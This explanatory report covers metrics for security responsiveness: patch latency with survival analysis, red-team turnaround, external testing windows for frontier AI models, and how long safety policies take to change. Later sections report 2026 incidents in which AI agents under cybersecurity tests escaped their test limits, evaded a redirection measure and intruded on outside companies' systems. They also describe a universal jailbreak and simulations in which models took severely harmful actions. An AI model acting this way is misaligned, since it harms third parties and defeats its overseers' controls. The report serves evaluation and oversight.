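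The average for closed flaws can also get worse when the team makes progress. If the team fixes all six remaining flaws on day 61, its average rises from 18.75 days to 44.1. A manager judged on that number therefore has an incentive to leave old flaws unfixed.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, solves this problem by including the cases that are still open. A flaw that has been open for 60 days is a censored case, meaning that its full duration is unknown but longer than 60 days. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share still open step by step. Each time the team fixes a flaw, the analyst multiplies the previous share by the fraction of flaws under observation that remained open.

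In the example, the share still open falls to 9/10 on day 5, then to 9/10 × 8/9 = 8/10 on day 10, 7/10 on day 20 and 6/10 on day 40. Because every flaw was found on the same day, these values match a simple count of the flaws still open. The method becomes useful when the team finds flaws at different times. Suppose two of the six open flaws were found only 30 days ago. They count as open up to day 30 and then leave the calculation, because their status on day 40 is not yet known. That leaves five flaws under observation on day 40, and the team fixes one of them, so the share still open becomes 0.7 × 4/5 = 0.56. If the analyst had deleted the two recent flaws instead, four of the remaining eight would have been closed by day 40, and the team would have reported a median of 40 days that it had not achieved.

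The method assumes that flaws that leave the calculation early would have closed at about the same rate as the others. This assumption fails when a team marks a difficult flaw as an "accepted risk" and stops tracking it. Such flaws should stay in the data as open, with the date the team accepted the risk.

Abbasi presents a survival curve based on more than a billion records over four years, starting when CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue. In the 2025 data, 35% of instances were still open 28 days later, up from 27% the year before, and about 9% showed no sign of being closed. The median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days, so a company that tracked only the median would have missed the deterioration.

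A list of currently open flaws has the opposite bias. It makes patching look slower than it usually is, because slow cases pile up on the list while quick ones soon leave it. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from Detectify, a security company, on 1,293 firms. Of their open flaws in the two most serious classes, 86% to 97% were more than 90 days old. This does not mean that most flaws take more than 90 days to fix. Suppose a firm finds ten flaws a week, fixes nine of them after a week and takes 100 weeks to fix the tenth. In the long run it has about 109 open flaws, and 80% of them are more than 90 days old, although it fixes 90% of its flaws within a week. The list is still a good guide to what attackers can find today.

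### Spare capacity

After a capability jump, a team may have many more flaws to patch at once. How well it copes depends on its spare capacity, the extra work it could take on before its backlog starts to grow. Its speed in a normal month is a poor guide to how it will cope.

A team that can fix 12 flaws a week keeps up when 10 arrive. If 15 arrive each week, its backlog grows by 3 a week and reaches 78 after 26 weeks. A new flaw at the end of the queue then waits 78 / 12 = 6.5 weeks, even though the team now fixes 12 flaws a week, up from 10.

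The backlog also outlasts the surge. When arrivals fall back to 10 a week, the team can reduce its backlog of 78 by only 2 a week, so it needs another 39 weeks to catch up, and the half-year surge delays its work for well over a year in total.

A second team might test every patch more thoroughly and normally take ten days per flaw, compared with the first team's three. If it has enough staff to fix 18 flaws a week, it still takes ten days per flaw when 15 arrive in a week. Ranking the two teams by their speed before the surge would therefore favor the wrong one.

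An increase from 10 to 15 is realistic, since the median organization in Verizon's data had 50% more catalogued flaws to patch than the year before. Abbasi reports that over four years, instances linked to the catalogue grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and those still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. Some of that growth may reflect a longer catalogue and more scanned machines. Organizations also closed more instances than ever, so they did not slow down. A team working at full capacity that takes urgent flaws first would produce the same pattern, with a steady median time for the flaws it closes and a growing number left open.

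Abbasi concludes that extra staff and better tools cannot close the gap and that organizations need automated repair, which Qualys sells. The records support the claim that the work has outgrown capacity better than they support the proposed remedy. Some organizations patch flaws before CISA lists them. They patched 63.7 million instances this way in 2025, 30% more than a year earlier, but these fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total because the total grew faster.

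Sometimes a backlog forces a service to close. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes programmes that invited outsiders to report flaws and shut down when they received more reports than their staff could handle. One of these was run by the software project cURL.

Ordinary records can hide spare capacity. In a quiet week the team above closes 10 flaws because only 10 arrive, so its average of 10 can't be used to tell whether it could close 12 or 20. The organization should look at weeks when work was waiting, leave out those with heavy overtime, and take the typical number of fixes as the team's capacity. If there are no such weeks, it can hold back a batch of minor updates, release them all at once and see how many the team completes. It should count finished and checked installations, because the bottleneck may be the testers or a rule that allows changes to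 a live system only on certain nights. Hiring more engineers would not help with either.

### Does slow patching predict breaches?

If update cadence is a useful leading indicator, organizations that patch slowly should later suffer more harm. Evidence from several studies supports this link more strongly for flaws left unpatched for a long time than for median patching speed.

For each sector of the economy, Moody's measured the share of organizations that in February 2024 had a catalogued flaw that had been open for at least 45 days, and the share that suffered a cyber incident over the next two years. Sectors with more long-open flaws had more incidents, but Moody's found no clear relationship between a sector's median repair time and its incidents. Its explanation is that the median describes typical performance, while attackers need only one of the flaws that stay open. This is also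 the reason to report exposure alongside median latency.

The number of internet-facing systems an organization has is a serious confounder for this result. Organizations with more of these systems have more places for old flaws to survive and offer attackers more targets. In the same data, 78% of organizations in the top tenth by number of such systems had a catalogued flaw open for at least 45 days, compared with 7.2% in the bottom tenth. Median repair time showed no clear relationship with size. The number of long-open flaws may therefore have predicted incidents partly because it measures size. Even a solid pattern across sectors would not establish that, of two banks, the one that patches more slowly is more likely to have an incident.

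An older study, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015), used 258 outside measurements of organizations' networks to predict which organizations would have security incidents. Some measurements recorded faulty configurations. Others recorded how much spam, phishing and hostile scanning came from a network over 60 days, and how long each bout lasted before someone cleaned it up. The study matched these measurements with more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014, then trained a statistical model on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. The model flagged 90% of the later victims and 10% of the organizations with no reported incident.

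None of the 258 measurements tracked patching speed directly. The nearest were the length and frequency of the bad spells, which together had about twice as much weight in the model as the size of the spells. When each group of measurements was tested alone, the group containing these predicted best. The researchers suggest that an organization's people and processes change slowly, which makes past responsiveness a good guide to the future. That is encouraging for measuring readiness in general, but it is only indirect evidence about patching.

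The 90% figure is also less useful than it sounds, because reported victims are rare. The researchers divided the internet into about 2.9 million networks. If the model flagged 10% of them, it would raise about 290,000 false alarms to find 900 of 1,000 victims, so only about 1 flagged network in 320 would be a known victim. That is nine times the average risk, which could help an insurer set prices, but it gives a single company little idea of whether it will be attacked. Some of the false alarms may have been victims that never reported an incident. Two of the researchers also had commercial ties to a company called QuadMetrics. One worked there, and the other was affiliated with both the company and the University of Michigan.

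Insurers have data that outsiders lack. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, published *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* in 2023. The study matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each safeguard, it divided the incident rate among organizations without the safeguard by the rate among those with it. A result of 2 means that organizations without the safeguard had twice the incident rate.

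Organizations that aimed to patch high-severity flaws within seven days did better, with a ratio of 2.19. The ratio was only 1.57 for those with the same target for critical flaws, the most severe class. These are targets, so the study does not show how fast anyone patched. It also considered each safeguard separately, although organizations that have one often have others.

The two ratios are odd if fast patching itself provides the protection, because the link is weaker for the more dangerous flaws. They make more sense if a seven-day target is partly a sign of a well-run organization. More than half of the organizations had that target for critical flaws, but only 24% had it for high-severity ones, and those 24% were probably careful in many other ways too.

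Differences in how well firms are run could produce the study's ratio of 1.57 even if the patching target had no effect. Suppose well-run firms have a 2% yearly risk of an incident and badly run firms 6%, whether or not they have the target. If 80% of firms with the target are well run, but only 40% of those without it, the average risk is 2.8% for firms with the target and 4.4% for firms without it, which gives the same ratio.

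In later work, the same company similarly found that organizations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event (Marsh McLennan, 2025). Rehearsals mostly help after attackers are inside, so at least part of this link probably reflects good management in general. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, the company now thinks the difference between organizations lies in how well they deploy and maintain their controls, which supports measuring actual patching times.

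Bitsight reports a more direct result, from a Marsh McLennan study that compared thousands of organizations with and without incidents. Of 14 Bitsight measures that correlated with incidents, patching cadence ranked first. But the measure includes how many of an organization's systems have important flaws, so it mixes speed with exposure and perhaps with size. Both companies also benefit when a score predicts well, because Bitsight sells these scores and Marsh McLennan sells insurance and advice based on such findings.

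Confounding matters less when patching speed is used to predict break-ins than when it is used to prevent them. An insurer can use patching speed to identify badly run firms even if faster patching prevents nothing. But a company that improves its patching only to raise its score may gain little safety. All of these studies concern ordinary break-ins, and none tests whether companies that patch quickly cope better when a new AI model defeats a rule or a permission. For now, the best-supported measure is the number of serious flaws open for more than 45 days divided by the number of systems, with the median as a secondary figure.

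### Speed and stability when AI writes the changes

A fast update can cause harm if it breaks the system it was meant to protect. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, therefore measures both speed and stability. Its speed measures include deployment frequency, or how often a team puts changes into live use, and change lead time, the time from when a programmer submits a change until it is live. For stability, it uses the change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and made to fix problems users have noticed. DORA also times recovery from failed changes. For a company that writes its own software, change lead time is a good everyday substitute for patching speed, because an emergency fix usually goes through the same tests and approvals as any other change.

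DORA's earlier surveys generally found that faster teams were also more stable, so speed did not have to come with more failures. But its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% fall in stability. In its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, which drew on nearly 5,000 people, AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability. One plausible explanation is that teams had learned to produce changes faster with AI, but their testing had not caught up. These are correlations from surveys, so they cannot establish that AI caused the failures, and tools have improved a great deal since 2025.

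AI can improve a company's cadence figure while making its response less safe. Suppose a company installs 40 patches a month and 5% of them cause a failure, which makes 2 failures. If it installs 80 with AI but 10% fail, it has 8 failures, four times as many from twice the patches. Failures can also slow later patching, because managers who have been through several outages become reluctant to approve the next change. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) describes research by Chainguard, a seller of secure software components, that found business priorities and the risk of disruption were among the reasons large companies leave serious flaws open. A company that reports its cadence should also report the number of failed changes.

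## Measuring red-team turnaround

Red-team turnaround is the time from the red team's first access to a new AI model until every serious weakness the team found has a fix that has passed a retest. It includes the search for weaknesses because an organization usually has to look for them before it can fix them, whereas a patch repairs a flaw that somebody has already found.

For each serious finding, the organization should record the dates of the report, the fix and the passed retest. It also needs a written definition of "serious" before the test begins, or a manager could finish early by downgrading the remaining findings. The retest should vary the original attack, since a filter that blocks one wording of a dangerous request may let another through. Many weaknesses appear in only some attempts, so the organization must decide how many attempts a retest needs. Thirty clean attempts, for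 instance, are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% (at 95% confidence).

### A test with 20 findings

Suppose a red team gets access to a model on day 0 and delivers a report on day 7 with 20 serious findings. Fixes for 12 of them pass a retest by day 21, and fixes for a total of 17 pass by day 45. The company could truthfully say either that the test took seven days, because the report arrived on day 7, or that it is not yet complete, because three findings are still open.

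On day 60, the records support these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How long did the report take? | 7 days |
| How long until half the findings passed a retest? | At most 21 days |
| How long until 80% passed? | More than 21 days, at most 45 |
| How long until all of them passed? | More than 60 days |

The last row gives the turnaround as defined here, which is censored until the three open findings close. The company should publish all four answers, because one can look good while another looks bad.

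If the company had released the model on day 30, between three and eight serious findings would still have been open. Customers would learn more from that number than from any of the durations. Each finding still open at launch needs a named owner and a temporary safeguard, such as switching off the affected feature.

The dates also show where extra staff would help. Here the testers needed a week, but the engineers have spent more than seven weeks on fixes. Hiring more testers would shorten only the testing, and it might produce more findings for the same engineers to fix.

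### Developers and buyers

A developer can fix a problem by retraining the model, adding a filter or restricting access. But the model keeps changing during testing, so a fix that worked on one version may fail on the version that customers receive. The final retest therefore has to use the launch configuration.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak of this kind. OpenAI could therefore record the finding as closed, although AISI could not run the tests it needed to check the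 final version. A developer's records should name who performed each retest, and a pass should carry more weight when it comes from the people who found the weakness.

A company that buys a model tests the system it has built around the model, including the data the model can read and the tools it can use. A bank, for example, needs to know whether its assistant will reveal one customer's balance to another, which the developer cannot test without the bank's setup. The bank's turnaround time starts when its testers can use the new version. Some buyers can begin before launch. Anthropic reports that customers with early access to Claude Fable 5 ran their own tests on it.

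The bank can narrow permissions, filter outputs or require human approval, but it can't repair the model itself. Suppose it finds ten serious weaknesses and closes seven by day 10 through narrower permissions. The other three need a new version from the supplier, which arrives on day 50 and passes the bank's retest on day 55. The turnaround is 55 days, of which the bank spent 15 working and 40 waiting. The bank should include the wait in the total because customers are at risk throughout it, but report it separately because only the supplier can shorten it.

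### Testing windows at leading developers

Most public figures cover only the first part of turnaround, the time testers get with a model before its release. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report, which cited eight people familiar with the matter, also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". When later asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

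The six-month comparison needs some care. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but did not state how long each had access. In August 2025, British lawmakers asked Google to publish the testing timeline for each release and name the outside bodies involved, Fortune (2025) reported.

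Developers and outside testers have disclosed some windows for models launched in 2025 and 2026. These come from miclchen's list, which quotes developers' system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) and the testers' own reports:

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
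| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the document |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

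An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it. The list leaves out every model without a published duration, so it may not represent the industry. It broadly agrees with *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which found that outside testers rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch.

The table shows more clearly that testing windows are short than that they keep shrinking. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 but three weeks with GPT-5. AISI's time with two of Anthropic's Opus models fell from eight days to three working days, but miclchen lists an unchanged one-week window for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, with the same two models.

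Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that evaluators often get much less time. AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20 days. METR came closest to the standard with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release.

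According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who have one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They can try known attacks and run public benchmarks, but they usually lack time to design new tests or to repeat ones that failed for technical reasons. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, had too little time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version 12 days before the launch and a second two days after that. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. A company that counted only findings would have recorded none from Apollo, the same as if Apollo had finished its tests and found no problems.

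However, longer windows take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the version tested no longer resembles the one released. A developer could reduce this problem by giving testers an early version to design their tests on and reserving a few days for testing the final one.

How much testers can learn in a day also depends on what they can see. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning. A week of such access can reveal more than a month of typing questions into the public product. The public learned more from METR's post than ordinary access would have revealed, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

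Outside testers sometimes get no time with a model before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release around the same time. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later AISI review can still uncover problems, but too late for Anthropic to change its safeguards before launch.

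All these figures describe access and testing. Without the dates of fixes and retests, outsiders cannot calculate the full turnaround or test whether a short one predicts fewer problems after release. The indicator's predictive validity is therefore unknown, and the only support for it is common sense and an analogy with patching.

### Skilled or shallow testing

A team may finish in six days because it has automated its routine tests and has engineers waiting to fix what it finds, or because it skipped the difficult tests. Shallow testing also shortens the later stages, because the team finds fewer problems to fix.

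Three further measures help to tell the two teams apart. The figures here are invented:

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team turnaround | 6 days | 6 days |
| Planned scenarios tested | 36 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Old weaknesses that came back | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Serious flaws found in the 90 days after release | 1 | 6 |

The first of the three, coverage, is the share of planned scenarios that the team tested. The team can calculate it before launch, but it depends on the plan. A team can reach 100% by planning only a few scenarios, and coverage doesn't account for dangers that nobody thought of.

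A second, independent team can be used to estimate roughly how many weaknesses the first one missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team found two-thirds of the weaknesses that the second team found. If it also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, the total is about 20 ÷ 2/3 = 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both teams rely on the same tools, because they will tend to find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones.

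Repeat findings show which fixes did not last. An October 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, describes AI agents that probed Epoch AI's live website during safety tests by the company Trajectory Labs. In a later test that nobody had approved, the agents got around a measure meant to redirect them and reached the site again. Epoch AI reported that they had not accessed any private information.

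Flaws found after release are the most direct check on a test, but they are found too late to help with the model tested. Their number also depends on how many people use the model and how hard they look. A company should count them over a fixed period, such as 90 days, and use the result to judge its next test. It can also record the effort needed to find a weakness. If experts broke the safeguards in six hours before a fix but could not break them in 60 hours afterwards, the fix probably helped.

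A day of testing is less informative if the model can recognize that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently in the test than in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can recognize when they are being tested.

### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026, several organizations discovered that models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Red-team turnaround would not have revealed this, because it measures how fast people deal with weaknesses in the model and leaves out failures of the test. The dates of the incidents show how long such failures can last:

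| Organization | When it happened | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside systems affected from 9 July | Alert on 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | The earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Google, three incidents | May | Developers notified in late July | 18 September |

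Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

The delay before detection was usually much longer than the response that followed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July, two days after the OpenAI disclosure that prompted it. Staff had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, but nobody had looked in the roughly three months since. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

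The first search also missed a group of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only while gathering material for METR. In September, Anthropic reported that it had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. A company that reports how quickly it finished a search should therefore also report how much it searched.

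OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents breaking the limits of their tests, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those early signs were. Their staff closed a known route, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had found new ways around the limits, and the next day they reached an outside company's platform. OpenAI did not connect its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until 20 July. Retesting the agents' behaviour, as well as the route they had used, might have caught the problem before testing resumed.

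AISI was much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts containment at about an hour after the alert, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public disclosure to 4 August, a week after detection. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it acknowledged that it had not revisited this judgment quickly enough as models improved. This is a small example of how a capability jump can make an existing rule inadequate. AISI says its follow-up analysis appeared on 23 October, about 12 weeks after detection.

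Several of the failures involved more than one organization. Anthropic and Google both used the testing company Irregular, whose test environment had internet access it was not supposed to have. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July and had since fixed all known issues on its side. When several developers use the same tester, one mistake can affect all of them, so their results are less independent than they appear.

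Tasks without a legitimate solution were another common factor. At OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. A team can reduce this risk with little effort by confirming before the test that each task has a permitted solution. AISI is now adding this check.

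Anthropic's later work also shows why a retest needs a pass mark. In July the company had described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted its earlier strong claims about what they had believed. When it recreated the conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way in roughly 30%. That is a large improvement, and yet by any sensible pass mark the finding is still open. (Anthropic is cautious about how far results from a simulation apply to the real world.)

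Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and AISI is building live monitoring and tighter network controls. This preparation takes time, mostly before testers get access and turnaround begins. An organization should record preparation time separately from turnaround and confirm before day 0 that the test environment can contain the new model. If preparation counts toward turnaround, teams that skip these checks will look fastest.

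## Measuring how long policies take to change

Policy revision latency, the time from a jump in AI capability until a revised rule takes effect, is harder to measure than patching speed. Patching tools log dates automatically, but people usually have to reconstruct policy revision times from document histories and committee minutes. They also have to judge whether the revision was related to the new model.

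### Dating a rule change

An organization should record five dates for each policy change: the trigger, the first draft, the approval, the day the rule takes effect and the first enforcement. Suppose a bank identifies callers by voice, and a model that can imitate their voices becomes available on 1 March. The bank decides to require a second proof of identity.

| Event | Date | Days since trigger | Source of the date |
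|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1 March | 0 | The model's release notes |
| First draft | 20 March | 19 | Document history |
| Approval | 14 April | 44 | Committee minutes |
| Rule takes effect | 1 May | 61 | The rule itself |
| First enforcement | 9 June | 100 | Record of the first caller refused |

The bank's policy revision latency is 61 days. The longest wait before the rule took effect was the 25 days between draft and approval, so an emergency committee meeting might have saved more time than faster drafting. The first refusal came 39 days after the rule took effect. Staff may have ignored the rule until June, or every caller before then may have had a second proof. The bank could have found out which by placing a test call with an imitated voice on 1 May.

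Such tests matter because a rule can be in force while the control behind it has a gap. Anthropic's policy requires classifiers, which screen user requests and model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. Reading the policy alone would not have revealed the gap.

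Two people should also compare the old and new texts independently and code each provision separately as tightened, loosened or only reworded. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, shows why. It required Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it redacts a public risk report, which is a tightening. It also let the company share fully unredacted reports with as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them, and let a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. Both are loosenings, although Anthropic gave reasons for them (secrecy in a growing company, and more thorough reports). Two careful coders could disagree about whether a fourth change narrowed or clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

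### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that defines dangerous levels of AI ability and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. The dates below come from Anthropic's changelog, OpenAI's documents and the version list on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page.

| Version | Date | What prompted it, according to the developer |
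|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A year's experience with the first version |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A need to clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | A judgment that defending against skilled insiders was unnecessary at this level |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Concern that pausing alone would leave less careful rivals to set the pace |
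| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Readers' questions about unclear wording |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No reason in the changelog; it strengthened outside review |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A better match to the threat from new biological and chemical weapons |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Difficulty in defining the threshold for automated research |
| OpenAI beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
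| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | More capable models, which need safeguards that work in practice |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework (a separate document) | 28 May 2026 | New legal requirements in California and the European Union |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | No reason in the version list |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A wider range of risks and a refined way of assessing them |
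| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No reason in the version list |

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two. No entry in Anthropic's changelog lists a new model as the reason for a revision. The table therefore gives the time between versions, and only rarely the time between a new model and the policy revision it prompted.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test because its announcement on 7 April 2026 made so many security rules inadequate. Anthropic released the next version of its policy 22 days later, but the change had nothing to do with hacking. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports. None of the policy's capability thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds that omission odd "even now", while acknowledging the argument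 that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so a revision adding a cyber threshold would be a censored case, still open after 239 days. Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview from the start, even without a cyber threshold in this policy.

Automated counts are worse still. On 11 August 2026 the tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) logged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The only change was a different featured article on the web page. (A company judged on its number of revisions could produce such updates at will.)

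Some real revisions weaken a framework. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under version 2, the company would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasized stronger requirements for reducing risks. Both descriptions can be accurate, since one commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new version for covering misaligned models used inside the company but considered its safeguards too vague to be much of a commitment. Coders who relied on the company's summary would have recorded the stronger requirements and missed the looser limits on release.

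Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is easier to classify. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the update raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, but calls the new section on governance thin.

Nobody knows whether revising policies faster predicts fewer incidents, because three developers and about fifteen versions are too few to test it. A larger sample would have to come from ordinary organizations, such as the schools and companies that wrote rules after ChatGPT appeared.

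### Anthropic's threshold in autumn 2026

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that automates research, which can be met in either of two ways. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. This threshold concerns the pace of progress rather than a capability jump by one particular model, but the policy treats both as reasons for stronger controls.

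Doubling the rate of progress squares a year's growth factor. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, for 9-fold growth overall. A year at double the rate brings two normal years of progress, or 9² = 81-fold growth.

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3 rather than 2. In the policy's example, those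 two factors would give annual growth of about 17-fold (9^1.3) and 729-fold (9³).

The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) criticized what Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. That is below 2, but the uncertainty is many times larger than the gap. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,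 2026), read the November evidence as showing that it had been crossed by then.

Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the prospectus describes a trend and the report covers a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who watched only those pages would have missed the date.

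Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported this pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

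Anthropic's response time can therefore be anything from under three weeks to almost seven months:

| If the clock starts on | Days to "threshold met" (10 November) | Days to the three measures (30 November) | Days to a revised policy (open on 2 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May, when METR criticized an earlier risk report | 186 | 206 | More than 208 |
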